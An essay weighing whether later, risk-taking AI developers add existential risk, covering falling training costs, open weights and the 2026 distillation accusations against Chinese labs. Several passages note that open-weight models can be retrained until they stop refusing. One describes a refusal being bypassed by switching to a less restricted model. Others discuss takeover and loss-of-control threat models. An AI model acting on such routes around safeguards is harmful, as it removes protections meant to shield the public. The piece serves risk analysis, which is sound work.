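# Risk-taking developers of advanced AI, and whether systems that lag the frontier pose an existential risk

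## The argument and the terms it uses

The cost of building an artificial intelligence (AI) system of a given capability falls over time, so many more developers can eventually afford to build a system that only a few companies could afford at first. Some of these newcomers will take risks that the first builders refused. People who study the dangers of AI disagree about how much this adds to the risk to humanity's survival. Some think a careless or malicious developer will eventually build a system that nobody can contain. Others think much stronger systems will already exist by then and will keep the later ones in check, so nearly all the existential risk comes from the leading developers.

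### What the terms mean

In this dispute, the *frontier* means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers who build them. A *lagging developer* reaches a given level of capability later than the frontier does, and the *lag* is the time between the two. A lagging system may still be able to do things that no machine could do three years earlier. A *risk-taking actor* is a developer or user who goes ahead where a more careful one, with the same information, would stop or add safeguards. The term covers hasty actors as well as malicious ones.

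A frontier model starts as a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters or *weights*. The developer feeds the network text, code and images, has it predict the next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its later predictions. In further rounds of training, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards the attempts that succeed. Developers also use these rounds to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

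*Compute* is the amount of computation used to train or run a model, counted in operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Running the trained model takes only about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10¹¹ per token in this case, so training it once takes as much compute as running it for about thirty trillion tokens. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without doing that training.

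Some developers, including large companies, release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio places open weights somewhere in the middle of a range of access, where the developer shares the weights and the code that runs them but not the training code or the data. He says open weights speed up research, including safety research, and his own group works with such models. He also sees the sharing of power as a political benefit. But he says that once an open model has dangerous capabilities, nobody can keep bad actors from using it, and that a user can simply delete the lines of code that make it safe. Meta, the owner of Facebook, said in August 2026 that it was opening the weights of a model named Muse Glimmer. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), a version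 of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 was to follow within weeks.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A catastrophe from which people can recover is not existential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar distinction in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He defines "existential catastrophe" as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent blighting of its prospects, and "civilizational devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the present population is about 1.2 billion people. Humanity could recover from an engineered pandemic on that scale, so someone can consistently hold that lagging developers add little existential risk while expecting them to do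 appalling damage.

The clause about control also affects estimates of the risk. Greg Colbourn's *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* (2023), posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people in the effective altruism movement, asked optimists what they expected to go right. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.) Matthew Barnett replied that his probability was in the single digits if "doom" meant AI systems suddenly taking over and quickly killing everyone. His probability of human extinction or disempowerment from any cause was higher, especially over very long periods. Readers can learn little from an estimate of "the risk from AI" unless its author says which of these outcomes it covers.

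### Bergal's two scenarios

Asya Bergal (2020) set out the worry about late and numerous developers in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a short post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI. She describes two ways things could go wrong. In the first, a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. In the second, somebody builds a safe AGI first, but it lacks the defensive advantage needed to protect the world against the unsafe ones that soon follow.

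She names four conditions that make the first scenario especially likely:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Progress in AI waits on software more than on compute, so that a good idea, once out, is most of what a newcomer needs.
- The compute available to individuals grows quickly, and unsafe AGI turns out to be a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI is.
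- Organisations are bad at keeping software secret for long, either because their information security is poor or because somebody is willing to go as far as extortion to get it out of researchers.

The list reflects how Bergal saw machine learning in 2020. Large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier, and smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Researchers published freely, and a laboratory that stopped publishing would have found it harder to recruit. Bergal offers this picture as an intuition, without measurements, and says she is unsure whether it marks out a distinct class of scenarios. Her impression was that most attention had gone to races among a few large actors. She does think an existential catastrophe is much more likely once the ability to build AGI spreads beyond a handful of well-funded developers.

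The phrase "vulnerable world" in her title comes from Bostrom. He asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had required only some glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery and somebody would talk, and a ban on the materials would fail because glass and metal are everywhere. Among billions of people, a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would use the weapon even at great cost to themselves. His hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely as long as three conditions remain roughly as they are now: states cannot watch and stop every small group, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary widely. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that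 it is false.

Bostrom's example is relevant to lagging developers because the defender's superior strength doesn't help. A government with ten thousand warheads could not use them to protect its cities from a student who can make a nuclear bomb with a battery. Bostrom allows that such a period of vulnerability can end if a later technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop the attacks or their worst effects. People who are optimistic about lagging AI systems are in effect claiming that frontier systems will provide that technology before the lagging ones need to be stopped.

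### The reassuring argument in five premises

Set out in steps, their argument runs as follows.

1. The cost of a fixed capability falls, so more developers reach it.
2. Some of these developers take risks that the first developers refused.
3. By the time they reach it, the frontier is well ahead.
4. The leading systems are under human control, and the people who control them use them for defence.
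5. In such a world a weaker system cannot cause an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion is that later developers add little to the existential risk from the leaders, however large that risk is. Someone who is very pessimistic about the leaders can accept this without accepting premise 4, because if humanity permanently loses control of the frontier systems, the worst will have happened before the lagging developers finish training. The argument is reassuring only to those who think the leaders have a fair chance of avoiding that outcome.

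Bergal accepts the argument's first two premises, and the reassurance comes from the other three. In her first scenario, premise 4 is false because nobody has a safe AGI to defend with. In her second, somebody has built a safe AGI, but premise 5 is false.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun put forward an early version of the argument in a passage on Luke Muehlhauser's website. He wrote that if somebody built a malevolent AGI, the remedy would be a narrow AI whose only expertise is destroying it. Given equal computational resources, he argued, the narrow system would win because it could put all its power into that one goal, while the AGI would have to spend part of its own on taking over the world. The argument assumes that attack and defence are about equally hard and that somebody starts the defending system in time, but it does not require the defender to be ahead.

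Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that governments and institutions with more compute will be able to check bad actors with less, so long as everyone has access to similar generations of models, as TIME reported. He repeated the point in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. He writes that defenders will have more compute, which will let them draw "significantly more intelligence from the same models", and that in some cases they will also have more advanced models. He would rather have many superintelligent agents (AI systems beyond human ability that act on their users' behalf) checking one another than a single system controlled by a few people. Zuckerberg has an interest in this argument because Meta releases open-weight models, and he asks governments in the same essay not to restrict them.

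Zuckerberg's version changes what premise 3 has to mean. If defenders have the advantage because their models are better, the leading developers must stay ahead in capability and withhold their best work for at least a while. If the advantage comes from having more compute, they can release their best models openly without weakening the argument, which then depends on whether running more copies for longer stops an attacker who has the same model. Zuckerberg relies mostly on compute, and he has little choice, since he also writes that competitors copy and absorb innovations within months.

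### What the opponents deny

One answer to Colbourn's question gives the opposing view. Its author puts the chance of "massively catastrophic misalignment" (AI systems acting on goals their makers never intended, with disastrous results) below 20 per cent if OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic builds the first AGI, because all three seem relatively cautious. The estimate stays below 20 per cent if the first builder then somehow prevents everyone else from building one. If a less cautious developer overtakes the leaders, or if the leader cannot stop the many who come after, the author's overall estimate rises above 50 per cent, perhaps to between 75 and 90.

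By those numbers, failing to hold back the others adds more than thirty percentage points to the risk. Both figures are one person's judgements and do not come from a model. The higher figure also combines two different failures. Being overtaken contradicts premise 3. Keeping the lead but failing to stop the others contradicts premise 4 if the leader will not act, or premise 5 if it cannot. The author thought it likely that one of the three companies would come first, but was highly uncertain whether it could then stop the others. The author did not find the lower figure reassuring either, because even a 1 per cent chance of extinction seemed unacceptable.

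Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, although how fast costs fall is a separate question. Premise 2 also has few opponents. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, thinks AI development is more than a coordination problem because too many actors genuinely want to race, according to the summary of his July 2025 interview in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. People who doubt the premise tend to be a different kind of optimist. In Barnett's favoured scenario, before AI is dangerous enough to take over, politicians pass wide-ranging laws that let governments monitor computing resources and software. Risk-takers would then struggle to make progress, and nobody would need a stronger system to fight them.

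Zuckerberg casts doubt on premise 3 by describing a way for the lead to vanish. An AI system that improves its own efficiency might, he writes, extract a hundred times as much intelligence or more from each gigawatt of power, and so outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. He answers that several laboratories could reach that point at about the same time, and that companies like his must build so much compute that most of it can serve people's own goals. Colbourn raises a related doubt in reply to a commenter who imagined an AGI that declines to improve itself for fear of creating something more powerful. Such an AGI would also have to stop every less cautious AGI and be ahead of them when self-improvement becomes possible, which Colbourn thinks unlikely while developers race.

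Premise 4 contains two claims, that people control the leading systems and that they use those systems to defend everyone else. Colbourn rejects the first because he thinks people can control present AI only while it is weaker than they are. If he is right, premises 3 and 4 are in tension, because a longer lead means a stronger system, which is harder to control.

Some critics think the second claim fails even if developers can control their AI. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd (2024) supposes that developers do learn to make AGI follow its owners' intentions. He argues that the owners might still lack the nerve to take the drastic step of stopping everyone else, and that a half-hearted attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear war. AGIs that can improve themselves would then spread until a disaster occurs. When TIME asked about Zuckerberg's argument, Hamza Tariq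 Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, said that not all large actors are benevolent and that the most authoritarian states would probably use such models to stay in power.

The remaining premise, premise 5, depends heavily on the word "weaker", which suggests that systems can be ranked on a single scale. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* rejects that picture. It argues that progress has been jagged, with models far above human level in some fields and well below it in others, and that the first society-wide risks may come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre everywhere else. A system could then trail the frontier on nearly every test and still be strong enough in one dangerous field to pose such a risk. The premise also refers to only one weaker system. yefreitor, a participant in Colbourn's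 thread, agreed that no early AI agent could defeat humanity alone, but argued that a competitive ecosystem of them could permanently end humanity's chance to steer its civilisation, even while leaving most people alive in the short run.

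## How fast the cost of building a given system falls

The cost of training a system to a given level is the number of operations the training takes divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. Over time the first number falls and the second rises, and the two improvements multiply. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations as it did a year ago, and better methods cut the operations needed to a third, the cost of the same result falls by a factor of 4.2.

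*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gave an early measurement of how much of the fall comes from better software. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same period.

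Published estimates of hardware progress vary much less than those of algorithmic progress, whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding that operations per dollar on the graphics processors (GPUs) used for machine learning double about every two years, or grow 1.4 times a year. Chips that work with less precise numbers raised operations per dollar by up to another factor of ten. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 1.3 times a year, a figure from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models and chips.

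### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

The figure people quote most often, three times a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They used 230 language models and looked at each one's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Their starting point was a known formula,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. They added the calendar year to the formula, so that each parameter and each token counts for a little more as time passes, and fitted the result to the data. On the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, or some 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

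This method assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date, which is false. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by someone who worked on the 2024 paper, concedes this flaw and calls it potentially devastating. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower. The figure also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the data end in 2023.

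Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. Individual tests go out of date within a year or two because the models start getting nearly everything right. So they took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and fitted a statistical model that places every AI model on a single scale of capability, C. They then assumed that

C = s · log F + b,

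where F is training compute, s is the capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find s they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a recipe and differ in size. The average was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer with unchanged methods would have had to multiply its compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, to gain as much.

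The estimate of s is weak because it comes from only twelve models. The first Llama family alone gives a rate of 5× a year, Llama 2 gives 4× and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

A simpler method gives much higher numbers in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For a fixed score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, the post finds the first model in the data to reach that score, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly fall in compute. Across a range of scores, using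 models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores was 57-fold a year, rounded to 60 in the title.

The slopes range from about twofold a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000-fold at a score of 45. The series at 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same band about a week later, used far less, but the difference is too large to reflect a week of progress in the field. Leaving out the score of 45 lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25 but hardly changes the median, so the median of 16 is the more robust of the two headline figures. MIRI's overall estimate for the following year was 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

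A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that newer models are more heavily tuned to the tests, and pointed out that "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, move some of the cost from training to use. Both points suggest that 16 is too high as a measure of real ability per dollar. But the commenter thought 3 was too low for catching up, and predicted that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall about 13-fold over the next year, whereas MIRI had predicted 20-fold.

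After reviewing most of these estimates, Epoch AI's writer guesses a gain of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, but admits that the guess could change for arbitrary reasons. A simple check in the essay compares OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, from 2020. The two took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

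### Why catching up can be faster than leading

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how quickly better methods push the frontier forward, while MIRI measured how quickly the cost of matching an already achieved level of capability falls. MIRI's measure is the relevant one for lagging developers.

A follower knows that the goal is reachable and often knows roughly how the leader got there. It can also train on the output of the leader's model, a shortcut that Ho and colleagues tried to exclude by dropping distilled models from their data. A developer can't get the same help from its own models. As Epoch AI points out, a developer that has trained models with at most 10²⁵ operations can use them to make a cheap copy of what it already has, but not to reach a higher capability with the same 10²⁵ operations.

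The first model to reach a given capability may be built wastefully, as Grok 3 seems to have been, and later developers save money by avoiding that waste. So a 16-fold yearly fall in the cost of an old capability is compatible with much slower progress in the methods that leaders use to reach new ones. However, MIRI notes that extra compute may bring smaller and smaller gains at the frontier, in which case a better algorithm would help the leaders most.

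### Gains that appear only at large scale

The estimates so far give a single number for all developers, but some improvements help large developers much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares small LSTMs, a design that language researchers used before 2017, with small transformers, the design that replaced it. The transformer needed 7.9 times less training compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one, and the gap kept widening as the models grew.

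They then extrapolated to larger models. For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, their benchmark for 2023, they estimate that improvements since 2012 give a combined gain of about 3,360 times. For a run of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain might be only 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give in ten years. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88 per cent of the gain at the larger size, measured on a logarithmic scale.

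*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) found a similar pattern with a reduced version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any size together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The paper estimates that the transformer gives a gain of 10 to 50 times, but only for developers with enough compute to benefit from it.

These experiments used very small models. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for the comparison had 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 extend their curves across several orders of magnitude. If the extrapolation is right, a company that can pay for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's already gets the full benefit of the transformer. Epoch estimates that this Chinese model of September 2025 took 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, almost 300 times the benchmark for 2023. The finding is an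 obstacle for hobbyists and student groups, who would have to make up much of the "very large number of people" in Bergal's first scenario. It is less of an obstacle for a modest company or a government agency, unless the next big improvements help only at a scale that they can't reach either.

The finding also makes it risky to project old rates forward. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of modern models appears to gain 63 per cent in efficiency every year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when measured against ordinary transformers. A developer copying a 2026 system gains nothing from the inefficiency of LSTMs. MIRI's method largely avoids this problem because it compares recent models with each other.

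Better data also explains some of the progress. DeepSeek-V3 came almost six years after GPT-2, and a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would mean a million-fold gain over that period. Epoch AI's writer doubts that algorithms alone could have produced this, given how similar the two designs are, and credits better data with most of it. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 post on Dwarkesh Patel's site, compares improvements in models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with improvements in public training data over roughly the same years. The results seem to favour data, although the post calls that interpretation naive. If it is even partly right, small developers are better off than the experiments with LSTMs suggest, since anyone can use public training data.

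### From 500 million dollars to 5 million

Suppose that training a system with some dangerous capability costs 500 million dollars today. When can a developer with 5 million afford it? The cost has to fall by a factor of 100. If it falls by a factor of k every year, the wait in years is

T = ln(100) / ln(k).

Here k is the yearly gain in algorithms multiplied by 1.4 for hardware.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | k | Wait in years |
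|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 14 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 22.4 | 1.5 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 84 | 1.0 |

The rates in the table differ by a factor of 20, but the waits differ only by a factor of about three because the formula takes the logarithm of k. The wait is much more sensitive to the rate when progress is slow. With a gain of 2 times a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, the wait is 4.5 years. With no algorithmic progress, the bottom of the range that Ho and colleagues give, the wait would be almost 14 years from hardware progress alone.

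The wait grows less than proportionally as the budget shrinks. Someone with 50,000 dollars needs the cost to fall by a factor of 10,000, which takes only twice as long as a fall by a factor of 100. That is 6.4 years at the slowest rate in the table and about 2 at the fastest. But the formula is least reliable for budgets this small, because they buy so little compute that the gains from scale may start to disappear.

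The formula treats k as a constant, but k could change. Much of the progress comes from research that the leading companies pay for. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Its central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research effort made AI about 2.1 times more efficient to run. If training efficiency behaves similarly and the leaders stop expanding their research, costs will fall more slowly for their followers as well. If AI systems take over more of the research, costs could fall faster.

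### What the sum leaves out

DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, is the usual example of a cheap model that came close to the frontier. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chip. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had taken about 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for either chip, DeepSeek's final run cost about $5.6 million and Meta's about $62 million. The $5 million in the example would therefore buy roughly one run of DeepSeek-V3, if it works the first time and someone has already decided exactly what to run.

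Getting to that point takes experiments, and many of them fail. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that lots of ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. According to Josephson, DeepSeek's most valuable improvements were the kind that work best at scale, so a developer could not have tested them properly on a few chips. A follower can skip much of this work if the leader publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did, but it still has to get its own training runs to work.

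Suppose the 500 million dollars covers only the final run, and a whole programme costs ten times as much as its final run. A developer with 5 million dollars in total can then spend 500,000 dollars on the run, so the cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000. The wait grows by half, to 4.8 years at the slowest rate in the table and 1.6 years at the fastest. If the other costs fall as quickly as the cost of compute, a forecast that leaves them out is too early by roughly six months to a year and a half.

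Salaries don't fall like that. Twenty engineers at 250,000 dollars each would use up the whole 5 million in a year, however cheap the chips were. Some kinds of data are also expensive. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated tasks for models to practise on, and that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than a billion dollars in revenue. A lagging developer with little money would have to rely on free data, other people's models, and staff who accept lower pay or work for a cause they believe in.

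Leading companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, the later rounds of training that reward success, but publish little about how much compute it takes, so Epoch AI thinks none of the published rates fully captures it. MIRI leaves it out of its compute totals because it probably took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models in the data. xAI's Grok 4 is an exception, and if more developers follow that example, copying a frontier system will cost more than MIRI's totals suggest.

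According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of running a model at a given level of test performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after adjusting for competition between sellers and for cheaper hardware. Tadepalli combines four estimates, one based on running costs and three on training, to get a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. These rates are well below MIRI's for training, and a model that is cheap to train isn't always cheap to run. In MIRI's comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and beat it only seven and a half months later, but it cost more to run because it wrote many more tokens for each answer.

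MIRI doesn't think running costs matter much for catastrophic misuse, and cites a study in which AI models produced working cyber exploits for about 24 dollars each. That is a fair point about an attacker who needs one exploit. But a developer who wants to run a hundred thousand copies of a model around the clock would pay much more, and the cost of the final training run is a poor guide to how much.

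## Open weights, distillation and theft as cheaper routes

The wait of one to three years for a developer with 5 million dollars applies if it trains the system itself. It may get there sooner by using another developer's work, such as a model's weights or answers. The date then depends less on the price of compute than on what the other developer releases, sells or fails to protect.

### Open weights

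The main cost of using a downloaded open-weight model is hardware, which is expensive for the largest models. In *Open models recap*, open-model specialists Lambert and Brand discuss Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due out in July 2026. Brand says that just loading the model takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips, and that preparing it for further training will take a lot of engineering. Lambert thinks this could add a month before outsiders can adapt and use the model at scale.

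Other people often lower the hardware barrier to running open models. *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* (Fast Company Middle East) reports that soon after the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released GLM-5 in early 2026, somebody released a compressed version that runs locally without internet access. Users can also pay a company to run open models for them. One such company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Hosting companies can at least turn away dangerous customers, a safeguard that doesn't exist when users run a model on their own machines.

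Open-weight models have weaker safeguards. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer also can't screen requests or ban accounts when the model runs on someone else's machine. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability after release, it can remove the weights from its own site but can't delete the copies others have downloaded.

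The lack of outside control sometimes helps defenders. Brand describes how Hugging Face, which hosts open models, tried to use GPT and Claude to analyse an AI agent's attack on its systems. Both models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company used a GLM model, which was less capable but did not refuse.

How soon a capability becomes available this way depends on a few companies, and they change their minds, which a forecast based on training costs would miss. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1, while Alibaba seemed in April 2026 to be moving towards closed models. By July, according to Lambert, Alibaba had announced that its next big model would have open weights.

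### Distillation

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without access to its weights. A developer sends many prompts to a stronger "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. Written-out reasoning is especially valuable because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

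The student must already be a competent language model, but it can be an open-weight one. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. If a student with 100 billion parameters needed that many, training it would take 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, at 6 operations per parameter per token. Training a model of that size from scratch on 10 trillion tokens takes 2,500 times as many. A developer who distils into an open-weight model therefore pays for very little of the compute behind the finished system.

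The student model does not gain all of its teacher's abilities, however. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 per cent on MATH, a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 62.1 against 71.5. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 83.9 on MATH and 33.8 on GPQA. Epoch AI's writer would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities, and warns that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use.

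### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Chinese company MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven companies and gives much larger figures for some of them.

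| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
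| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | not accused | no figure |

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept exchanges for training. It says that in one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using Kimi. If this is true, some of the praise for these companies' models may have been for answers that Claude generated.

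OpenAI made a similar complaint in a February memo to a US House committee, saying DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). On 30 September it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Google complained about an unnamed actor that allegedly sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts, according to Fast Company Middle East.

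The US government has sided with the companies. MeriTalk reports that on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory that named six firms: Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai.

None of the three firms that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told the Global Times that distillation is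 common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Neither of Tian's points contradicts the specific allegation about fraudulent accounts. The American companies themselves face accusations of training on other people's data without permission, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

Uren doubts that the United States can do much to stop the practice. Many people in China, including students and programmers, want to use American models, and resellers get around the restrictions to sell them access at as much as 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. The resellers can then sell records of their customers' conversations with the models to Chinese developers as training data, and shutting down one company's accounts does not stop this trade.

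### How much of the catch-up it explains

The counts of exchanges measure how much the companies took, not how much their models improved. The strongest claim comes from the American agencies' advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, which describes distillation as the core of the Chinese firms' strategy. Anthropic says the firms' advances depend on distillation "in significant part". It also says that distillation brought significant gains in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but its report gives no figures for those gains. Anthropic competes with these firms and supports the export controls that limit their access to chips, so it has an interest in how much of their progress is attributed to distillation.

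Lambert and Brand think these claims go too far. They accept that Chinese laboratories use answers from stronger models early in post-training. But they say the strongest abilities now come from reinforcement learning, where a large run involves millions of attempts at tasks, and that using a frontier model to grade each attempt would be very expensive and probably too slow. They also argue that if distillation explained everything, anyone could catch up by training on Kimi K3's answers, but nobody has done so.

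Lambert adds that researchers don't know how to choose the best teacher. Many have tried switching to a stronger model as the source of reasoning examples, but didn't get the improvement they expected. He thinks distillation may gain a developer a few months in a specific field. Lambert and Brand also have a stake, since they advocate open models and oppose restrictions on distillation. However, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), Lambert attributed a large part of the catch-up to distillation, while predicting that reinforcement learning would make distillation less relevant.

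Epoch AI takes a middle position on whether followers can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distilling R1 into the Qwen models reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and a hundred or more on MATH. Broader evidence points to smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method.

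The writer's weak guess is that distillation narrows the tenfold gap by "several times" without closing it. If it cut the gap by a factor of four, the follower would still be behind by a factor of two and a half. The guess seems the most reasonable estimate at present, though the writer admits that the evidence is thin. The reduction could be much larger for a developer who wants only one narrow capability, which is the more worrying case for anyone who expects danger from a system that excels in a single field.

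### Whether a copier can overtake the original

A developer that only copies can at best match the leaders, so it needs its own innovations to get ahead. Epoch AI doubts that followers will innovate more than leaders. A shortage of compute may push followers to try unusual ideas that greatly reduce how much they need, but AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and the leaders can run more of them. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, produced many of the most important advances, including the transformer and reasoning models.

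Copying can still make overtaking easier, because a developer that spends less on catching up has more left for its own research. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company finds a new method and moves ahead, and others work out what it did and close the gap. Kimi K3 may beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on their combined score for tests of coding, research and office work. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble the public tests.

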